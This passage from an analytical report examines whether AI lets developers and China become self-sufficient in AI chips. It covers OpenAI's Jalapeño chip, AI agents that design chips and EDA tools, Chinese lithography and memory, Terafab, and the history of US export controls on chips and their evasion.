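OpenAI published the figures per watt, using each chip's official power rating. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, the GB200 at 1,200 and the GB300 at 1,400. Multiplying each result by the chip's rating gives the figures per chip, and on that measure Jalapeño falls behind on the two larger models. Measuring per watt makes sense for OpenAI, which, according to Shan and colleagues, is short of electricity for its data centres rather than money. But a company short of chips would care more about the per-chip figures, as would a regulator who counts chips.

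Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and were impressed, but had several reservations. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues had not run the full set of tests themselves. Each test was a single exchange with a fairly long input and a short answer, which is easier to optimise for than the long series of steps that AI agents take. The three models were not the newest or largest available. Blackwell was also the wrong chip to compare against, because Nvidia had begun shipping its successor, Rubin, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of its own chip.

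Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, from July 2026, and about the same output per dollar. Jalapeño could improve further, because only the Rubin tests used multi-token prediction, a technique for producing several tokens in one pass. Both systems were at an early stage. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom's profit margin being smaller than Nvidia's.

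None of these results concern training. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that the four-bit number format in which Jalapeño is fastest may not be precise enough for training. OpenAI is considering using its chips for training, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) describes the company as still highly dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia therefore remains important in training, which is what rules about frontier models mostly concern.

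### Programming a chip without CUDA

Many customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the company's platform for programming its chips. To get good performance, programmers write kernels, small programs that each run one operation fast on a particular chip. A developer that changes chips has to rewrite its kernels, and few people can do this well.

OpenAI had to write its software for Jalapeño from scratch. It reports that a team using Codex, its coding agent, got the three test models running fast within two months, though none had been in the original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the whole model did not necessarily speed up by as much. OpenAI had no kernel for the form of attention that DeepSeek's model uses, and according to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote an efficient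 one without the company's kernel engineers intervening. They think CUDA may no longer protect Nvidia.

That may be right for a company like OpenAI, but it is early to extend it to every developer. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program. The company also had its own kernel language, Gluon, and expert engineers who closely supervised the early work. A developer moving to an awkward chip that someone else designed would have a harder job. The results so far also come from a laboratory, and training a model across many thousands of chips requires much other software.

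Even so, a once-scarce skill is becoming easier to obtain, and this matters most outside the United States. CUDA has given Chinese developers a reason to want Nvidia's chips, whose export Washington controls, even when a domestic chip was available. If AI can rewrite their kernels for domestic chips in weeks, the export controls become less effective, provided that Chinese factories can make enough of those chips.

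### What OpenAI still buys

Several other companies contributed to Jalapeño.

| Part of the work | Company |
|---|---|
| Architecture and core design | OpenAI |
| Turning the design into silicon, and networking | Broadcom |
| Manufacturing the chip | TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC |
| HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory | Probably Samsung |
| Boards and racks | Celestica |
| Processors that manage the AI chips | AMD |

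Accounts differ on how much Broadcom did. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* describes "some help" with connectivity and other matters, while TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the chip a joint development. OpenAI's own announcement credits Broadcom with the silicon implementation, which includes much of the difficult work of turning RTL into a layout that TSMC can manufacture. On any of these accounts, OpenAI became self-sufficient in architecture but now depends on Broadcom instead of Nvidia for some of the other work.

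OpenAI will also need a great deal of TSMC's production capacity. It aims to have its own chips powering 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029. By Shan and colleagues' figures, a system of 128 chips needs about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 10 gigawatts would power as many as eight million chips before allowing for cooling. Each chip needs space on TSMC's most advanced production lines and several stacks of memory that only three companies make.

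The same figure shows why AI's effect on design costs probably didn't determine OpenAI's decision. Even a $400 million design would add only $50 per chip across eight million chips, which is trivial for hardware of this kind. Developers more likely held back because of the time design took, the shortage of experienced people and the risk of a bad chip. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips are generally not competitive. AI helps with the time and the shortage of people, and perhaps with the risk, if it lets a small team test many more versions before committing to one.

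For an American regulator, the change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI and Broadcom are both American companies and the foundry and memory makers are in the same places as before. But rules have to be written differently. A duty on companies that sell AI chips, such as a requirement to build in safeguards, might miss a chip that a developer has made for its own use, and OpenAI has told Axios that it has no plans to sell Jalapeño. To cover such chips, legislators would have to put the duty on whoever orders the chip from the foundry, or on the foundry itself.

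### Other developers' chips

Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, since well before language models could help, and uses them for both training and inference. Amazon and Microsoft have also designed their own. Companies of that size therefore never needed AI to design chips, and Google's case suggests that a developer can do without Nvidia even for training. But money and time don't guarantee a good chip. Shan and colleagues say that the chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft have had little success, despite being much older than OpenAI's.

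Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was planning a chip too. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that the company was hiring processor designers and verification experts, and intended to design the chip together with its future models. One job advertisement described simulations in which Claude, Anthropic's model, would learn to test new designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. This method uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input instead of a sample. Verification is a good target because it takes up so much of a chip's budget. Anthropic has reportedly discussed manufacturing with Samsung, whose share of the foundry market is much smaller than TSMC's. Using Samsung would give Anthropic a different foundry but would not make it more self-sufficient in manufacturing.

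### Agents that run free design software

AI could weaken the EDA companies by operating free design tools well enough to replace the commercial ones, or by writing new tools. Most of the evidence so far is about AI operating free tools.

Krishna and colleagues all work for Verkor, which offers its Design Conductor agent to chip designers. Verkor gave the agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor. In 12 hours, the agent wrote the RTL, tested it against a reference simulator, traced and fixed its own bugs, and produced a complete layout with OpenROAD, a free set of tools. The processor's clock ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz requested, and it performed roughly as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

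Nobody has manufactured the processor, and no foundry could do so from this layout. Designing for a real factory requires its process design kit, a set of files describing what the factory can print and how the circuits will behave. Foundries keep the kits for advanced processes confidential, so Verkor used ASAP7, a kit that academics wrote to imitate a 7 nm process. Cui and colleagues faced the same restriction and let their agents see only a public kit for an old 130 nm process. A developer with a foundry contract could let AI use a confidential kit by running the model on its own computers under the foundry's terms. But the kit is another thing designers can get only from a foundry, and AI can't produce it from public documents.

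Many open-source processors of this type exist, and the models' training data may have included them. Krishna and colleagues reject this objection, but their second project provides stronger evidence against it. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the agent used models released in April 2026 for a harder task. It spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it runs. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for the method. The agent chose the architecture, designed 5,129 arithmetic units, and found and fixed an error in its own circuit for calculating exponentials.

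This design exists on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other circuits. The agent put it there using AMD's proprietary Vivado software. The design would occupy an estimated 5.7 square millimetres if TSMC made it on a 16 nm process. Jalapeño's main die uses a much newer process and measures roughly 800 square millimetres, about the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Krishna and colleagues also found that human review had become the main bottleneck, which would get worse with a larger chip.

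Other groups have had similar results, which makes it less likely that Verkor's depend on marketing or secret methods. Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, took a comparable processor to a finished layout on one workstation, with free tools and a consumer AI subscription. In 48 hours, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, designed a prototype chip for running language models. Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* reports that the model used open-source tools and a 45 nm library, and that the chip's speed of 8,721 tokens per second comes from simulation. Moonshot labels the published design a demonstration. The agent in *ChipOmni* (2026) turned a plain-language description into a routed layout with 224,181 cells.

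*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes two small AI-assisted competition entries that the organisers sent for fabrication on the public 130 nm process. The larger has 6,492 cells, whereas a commercial AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

### Why chip designers still buy commercial tools

Two 2026 benchmarks tested agents on the full path from RTL to layout with commercial software. The agents that Li and colleagues tested failed near the beginning on their own. The researchers then gave them "skill packs", files of working scripts and debugging advice in which senior engineers also explained their choices. With these, the agents completed three designs of 15,000 to 35,000 cells for a real TSMC 28 nm process, with correct timing and no violations of the foundry's rules. The test did not check that each layout matched its circuit, which a real tape-out requires.

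*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of agent and four models on a small processor. Skill files helped with individual steps but did not make the agents finish reliably. Many failures came from commands that worked in one version of a tool but not in another. Li and colleagues wrote their skill files for one specific process and tool, which may be why theirs worked better. Both studies used models that are now several releases old, so the failure rates have probably fallen. The dependence on written expertise may last longer, because the companies with the best experts have little reason to publish what they know.

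EDA companies also sell agents. Synopsys (2026) introduced agents for chip design with Microsoft in July, and AMD uses them. Synopsys reports that one of them shortened the debugging cycle by up to 40 per cent, though this is the company's own figure for its best early result. Designers may even buy more EDA software if agents lead each engineer to run the tools more often. But Krishna and colleagues expect agents to make it easier to switch between companies' tools, because the agent would handle the differences. This would weaken each supplier's hold on its customers, but not the leverage of a government that has authority over all the suppliers.

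Writing a new tool is the more direct threat. Over 43 days in early 2026, an engineer at Normal Computing used AI agents to add about 580,000 lines of code to CIRCT, an open-source hardware project. In *Building an Open-Source Verilog Simulator with AI*, Ahle (2026) reports that the resulting simulator and other verification tools ran test programs no other open-source simulator could compile. Normal Computing sells agents for chip design, but Ahle acknowledges the simulator's limits. It is still 100 to 1,000 times slower than its competitors, so a test that takes them eight hours would take it one to eleven months. Ahle calls the project "not a replacement for commercial simulators", which have had decades of use to expose their faults.

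The speed may well improve, since Ahle lists several ways to compile the code more efficiently. Users' trust is harder to earn, because a single bug that the simulator misses can ruin a tape-out. Ahle puts a team's spending on commercial EDA software at millions of dollars a year, which is small compared with a $400 million chip. An American developer that expects to keep its access to this software would therefore gain almost nothing by replacing it, but a Chinese developer that expects to lose access has a much better reason to do so.

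### The 2025 restriction on sales to China

Chinese developers already have reason to fear losing access to US chip-design software. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three largest suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licences to sell it to China. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is based in the United States. The department withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease controls on rare-earth exports.

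Six weeks was too short to show the effect of a lasting ban. A chip project takes more than a year, and designers could probably continue for a while with software they had already installed. Software is also easier to copy than a lithography machine, so designers could evade a ban by using unlicensed copies. A supplier can withhold support, updates and compatibility with each new manufacturing process more effectively than it can withhold the software itself.

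Another ban would therefore affect older and leading-edge chips very differently. For older processes, Chinese designers have domestic suppliers such as Empyrean, free tools, and now agents that can operate them. The US government can't withdraw Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A ban might delay these designers by some months and make their designs somewhat worse. At the leading edge, foundries and EDA companies develop new processes and tools together. AI agents have so far built nothing close to a substitute for those tools, and a long ban could delay designs by a year or more. However, Chinese companies already struggle to get advanced AI chips manufactured, so for many of those designs manufacturing would be a tighter constraint than software.

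The 2025 restriction gave Washington something to trade for rare earths, but Chinese chip designers also learned from it that their supply could stop without warning. Most buyers could do little about that risk when replacing the tools would have taken thousands of engineers many years. Ahle's simulator suggests that one engineer can now build a first version of at least one tool in a few weeks. The slow work of making it fast and trustworthy could then begin before the next ban.

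## Can AI replace the factories and machines that make chips?

Turning a finished chip design into hardware takes a factory, and in the make-or-buy model above, AI could not reduce most of a factory's cost. AI can speed up the calculations engineers do between experiments, and it may reduce the number of experiments they need. But it has not yet supplied a lithography machine or a stack of memory to anyone who couldn't already get one.

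China is the best test because it has the money and a strong reason to make its own chips. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips will contain foreign memory.

### What a chip factory needs

An EUV lithography machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into plasma at about 200,000 degrees and gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which is focused by mirrors that each take months to make. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a machine costs around $250 million, and the most advanced ones weigh 180 tons. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. AI might have saved some of the design work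 in those 18 years, but presumably much of the time was spent building parts, seeing how they failed and rebuilding them.

Foundries that can't get EUV machines use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. The best of these are immersion machines, which have a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. To print lines finer than the machine can produce in one exposure, a foundry exposes the same layer of the chip several times, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misaligning the pattern.

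HBM is difficult to make for a different reason, which is that one bad layer can ruin a whole stack of memory dies. The manufacturer grinds memory wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacks the dies and connects them vertically. If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, 89 per cent of the stacks will work (0.99¹²). At 95 per cent per layer, only 54 per cent will. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor through a slab of silicon carrying thousands of fine wires, and a failure at this stage wastes working processors and memory.

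Materials are probably the easiest physical chokepoint to remove. China produces about 60 per cent of the world's primary germanium, according to the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026). Germanium and gallium are by-products of refining other metals, so the conference recommends adding recovery equipment at particular zinc and alumina refineries in allied countries. The product would cost more than China's, and governments would have to guarantee buyers, but adding the equipment is a much smaller job than building a foundry.

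The last requirement is know-how, which shows up in a factory's yield, the share of its dies that work. A simple formula for yield is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that 70 per cent of the dies work for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. D is then about 0.26, and an AI chip of 800 square millimetres from the same production line would yield only 12 per cent. Halving D would raise that to 35 per cent, nearly tripling the output of good chips without a single new machine. If AI can help a country that lacks machines, this is where it could help most.

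### One round of process development

To print a layer with narrower lines, a foundry's engineers first simulate how the light, the light-sensitive coating and the etching gases will behave, then choose settings to try. AI can replace a slow physics simulation with a fast approximation, but the approximation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. The engineers must then correct the mask, the plate that carries the pattern. Light blurs the pattern at this scale, so they distort the shapes on the mask until the blurred result matches the intended pattern. AI is well suited to this step because it is pure computation.

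Engineers then wait while a mask shop writes the new mask and the foundry runs wafers. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, and TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a finished processor. Huawei's Ascend AI chips take about eight months, according to a JP Morgan estimate in The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Engineers can save time by running only the steps they are testing, but some faults appear only in a complete circuit.

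When the wafers come out, engineers inspect and test them. AI can sort thousands of defect images, trace a pattern of faults to one machine, and suggest which experiment to run next.

A hypothetical project needs eight rounds of experiments, each with four weeks of computation and analysis and twelve weeks in the factory. If AI does the computation and analysis ten times as fast, each round shrinks from 16 weeks to 12.4, and the project takes 99 weeks instead of 128. If better choices also halve the number of rounds, the project takes 50 weeks. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from needing fewer experiments. Foundries run many experiments in parallel, so the real saving in time would be smaller.

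Some evidence on how many experiments AI can save comes from *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023). The paper describes a game in which engineers and algorithms chose settings for a simulated etching machine and paid for each test until the etched hole met a specification. The engineers were better at getting near the target, but the algorithms made the final adjustments at much lower cost. When an expert started and an algorithm finished, reaching the target cost half as much as when the expert worked alone.

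That is a large gain, but it was measured in a simulation of one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Most of the researchers worked for Lam Research, which sells etching machines. But unlike current AI models, their algorithms started with no knowledge of the physics, so the result may understate what AI can do now.

The gains in mask correction are bigger. Nvidia reported in 2024 that its cuLitho software had sped up the calculation 45 to 60 times in tests with TSMC, and that generative AI doubled the speed again. Most of the improvement came from moving the work from ordinary processors to graphics chips, and AI added only the final doubling. A faster calculation also doesn't reduce the months that wafers spend in the factory.

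Foundries keep their yields secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much AI has improved a working factory. AI probably helps the leading foundries most. TSMC processes a much larger number of advanced wafers than any newcomer, so it has more measurements for an AI model to learn from.

### China's machines

Chinese firms have replaced much of their foreign chipmaking equipment, but little of the lithography. According to figures from China's semiconductor industry association, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), domestic equipment made up 35 per cent of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share was over 40 per cent for etching and thin-film deposition, but 18 per cent for lithography, mostly tools for older chips and packaging.

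In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, turned out to be making immersion DUV machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with the 130 or so that ASML deploys in a typical year. The Chinese design resembles a machine ASML released in 2008. The first units are going to factories for testing, which can take a long time.

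The machines also rely on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and delays in getting them limited the 2026 output. The flagship machine has projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from second-hand ASML machines, which Reuters found on sale at Chinese auctions.

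The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. According to Reuters, a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had produced no working chips by that December. The main obstacle is the optics. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

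The Chinese light sources are also too weak. ASML's production machines generate about 600 watts, while a group in Harbin has reached around 100. The start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. The experts in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

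These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. A prototype could print a working chip years before anyone has a machine that a factory can run all day. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips. If China took half as long, helped by knowing that the method works, it would produce commercial chips in about 2034.

Until then, China's advanced chips depend on the ASML machines it already owns. These machines need parts and maintenance, which gives foreign governments some leverage even if they never stop another sale. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing them at five leading Chinese companies. Chinese factories have prepared for such a ban by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

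### China's chips

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the current ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. There is no firm public figure for SMIC's yield, but Huawei shrank its chip's two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 2025 model to about 400 in the 2026 model, probably to improve yield. With the defect density in the example above, that change would raise the yield of each die from 18 to 35 per cent.

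SMIC probably has enough capacity for now. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei could get millions of Ascend dies from 20,000 of those wafers. Memory is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and the memory in them comes from several sources.

| Chip | Number | Memory | How Huawei copes with the HBM control |
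|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | Does without HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the control or smuggled in 2025 | Stockpiling and evasion |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | National self-sufficiency |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Evasion |

Only 16 per cent of the chips have Chinese HBM. Half are 950PRs, which have no HBM because Huawei designed them for the prompt-processing stage of inference, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative.

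Even 240,000 may be far too many, because Epoch AI's figure depends on CXMT expanding quickly during 2026. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM.

Analysts compare chips of different strength by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic speed. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes 3.8 per cent as much. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, using generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei would make.

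With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's total output of computing power would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much. Rapid progress in Chinese memory would therefore only halve the overall gap, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

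Comparing arithmetic speed somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is generating its answer, Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384, though Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The extra power use matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity.

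A chipmaker with a small fraction of Nvidia's output can still supply a lot of computing power. Some laws on frontier models apply above 10²⁶ operations of training compute. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in a month, and Huawei will make the equivalent of almost nine times that many in 2026. Most of Huawei's chips suit inference better than training, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave up an attempt to train a model on its Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. But the obstacle was largely software, which AI is getting better at writing. China may therefore be able to train some large models while the controls still limit how many it can train and how many users it can serve.

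Regulators also can't infer from China's chip production how much computing power Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes foreign chips, smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, none of which makes China self-sufficient.

### Stacking older transistors

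Huawei hopes to get around the lithography controls by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, so that transistors from an older process fit into less area. It calls this method LogicFolding. Huawei says the first phone chip to use it has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 per cent less power. The company aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, far beyond anything SMIC can print in one layer.

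Stacking dies suits China's strengths, because its packaging companies have decades of experience and export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. But it is harder with AI chips, which are large and use hundreds of watts, than with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The worst problem is yield, the share of dies that work. If 12 per cent of large dies work and the factory bonds them untested, only about 1 per cent of two-die stacks will have two good dies. Testing the dies first would avoid much of this waste but would not raise their yield. Huawei does not plan an Ascend chip with stacked circuits until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly intends to stack much denser circuits.

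### Where China's progress came from

No one has published a measurement of AI's contribution to Chinese chipmaking. The timing suggests it has been small so far. The EUV project began around 2019, and its prototype was working by early 2025, before AI agents could do much engineering.

Reuters' sources say reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers, some of whom now work under false names. China's drive to recruit chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The reverse-engineering project also used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

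Money and compulsion also mattered. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and the third phase of its state chip fund has $47.5 billion, some of which the government is redirecting to lithography and design software. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. AI can't give a Chinese toolmaker customers willing to run its unproven machines and report the faults, but this rule does. A Bernstein analyst told the *Financial Times* that Huawei acts as project manager for the DUV effort, which requires thousands of suppliers and customers to coordinate.

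Much of China's AI chip output depends on stockpiled parts. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Production in 2027 will therefore be a better test of what China can make on its own.

AI may contribute more in the future. At the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machines while a camera over each desk records their work. A model could learn tacit knowledge from these recordings, though Reuters does not say that anyone is training AI on them.

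### American companies that want their own factories

Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla in Texas, is the most ambitious attempt at vertical integration in chipmaking. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026) reports that Tesla is building a research factory for about $3 billion that can process a few thousand wafers a month. Hong (2026), in *Everything's bigger in Texas*, puts the planned main factory at $16.8 billion and 100 million square feet. Musk aims for volume production in 2028, a schedule he calls "very aggressive" in Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

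The eventual goal is to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power. According to a news report on the industry forum SemiWiki, the investment could rise to $119 billion, and Bernstein estimates that producing a terawatt a year would take $5 trillion to $13 trillion. At those costs, $119 billion would buy capacity for about 9 to 24 gigawatts a year. That is a small fraction of the goal but plenty for one developer, since OpenAI is targeting 10 gigawatts of its chips by 2029.

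Terafab would not be self-sufficient in technology. It is licensing Intel's 14A manufacturing process and has reportedly begun ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Every other advanced foundry uses the same suppliers, and new customers have to wait. An analyst at the research firm Yole told EE Times that ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025 and had allocated its orders through 2027 to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In December, *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla to Weigh Intel as Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reported that late equipment had set the project back. Musk's companies have money and access to excellent AI, but neither has got them priority with equipment suppliers.

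If Terafab succeeds, an American regulator would gain a large foundry within its jurisdiction but might lose a source of information about who orders AI chips. SpaceX also owns an AI developer, xAI. A rule requiring foundries to report their AI chip customers would work less well when the foundry and the customer have the same owner, because neither would have a reason to expose the other.

Other American companies are trying to change lithography. xLight is developing a particle accelerator as a stronger light source for EUV machines, and the US government agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $150 million in the company. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had printed chip patterns with X-rays and planned to run its own factories. If Substrate's method worked at scale, ASML would lose its monopoly, but the alternative would fall under US authority. The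 Dutch government would therefore lose much more leverage than the US government.

### How AI could speed up industry itself

All of this evidence comes from a world in which people build the factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could change quickly once AI can do nearly all mental work. AI would first tell each human worker what to do and how, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think such a system could double in size about once a year with present physical technology, and much faster if it led to advanced nanotechnology.

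In the make-or-buy model, this would reduce the physical cost K. Compounding growth also makes low initial output matter less. If China made 20 immersion machines in 2027 and then doubled its output every year, it would make 160 in 2030, more than ASML makes now.

A system can double only as fast as its slowest essential part. Robots and the AI that controls them need chips, and chip factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started high-volume production in late 2024, even with an experienced workforce and a process that already worked in Taiwan. AI direction might well shorten construction, since crews could work around the clock with fewer mistakes. It would do less to speed up the mirrors for EUV lithography machines, which take months to make, or wafers, which spend three months in production. A new factory also needs many rounds of wafers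 before its yield is good. A tenfold rise in output within a few years therefore looks more plausible for buildings and simple machines than for EUV lithography.

Faster industrial growth would also help the existing suppliers. ASML and TSMC could use the same AI and robots, and they would already have working machines, staff and data. China's share of the world's computing power might then barely change, even as its total grew enormously. That would reassure a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. It would be much less reassuring if the government's goal were to prevent any developer outside its reach from training a dangerous model, because that depends on the developer's total computing power rather than its share.

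A regulator would probably get some warning. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers made on an Aishengna machine, with published speed and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 machines planned for 2027, and for a first wafer from the Shenzhen EUV prototype before 2028. The deliveries would be weaker evidence than the wafers if the new machines still contained German lenses and Japanese parts.

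## What does the evasion of chip export controls show?

China's factories make only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia sells, but some Chinese buyers get Nvidia's chips in breach of US export controls. This is evasion rather than self-sufficiency, because the chips are still Nvidia's. The number of chips they get this way measures how well Washington enforces its rules, and the prices they pay are evidence of what China cannot yet make for itself.

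### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. Gerut reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) that the stated aim was to hold back China's military modernisation, intelligence gathering and surveillance. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H800. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those too, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for them.

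The Trump administration then began to loosen the controls. In May 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January. In July it lifted the H20 restriction, but Beijing responded by limiting imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026, and the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

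Very few H200s reached China at first. Nvidia had sold none there by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the US allowed each company about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

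In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

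Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation over smuggling. The board reinstated him on 23 November, as Stanciuc reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). Between those dates, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and BIS tightened export controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

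Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule also covers data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer is not on an approved list. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese developer that designs its own chip therefore faces much the same control at TSMC as it would when buying from Nvidia.

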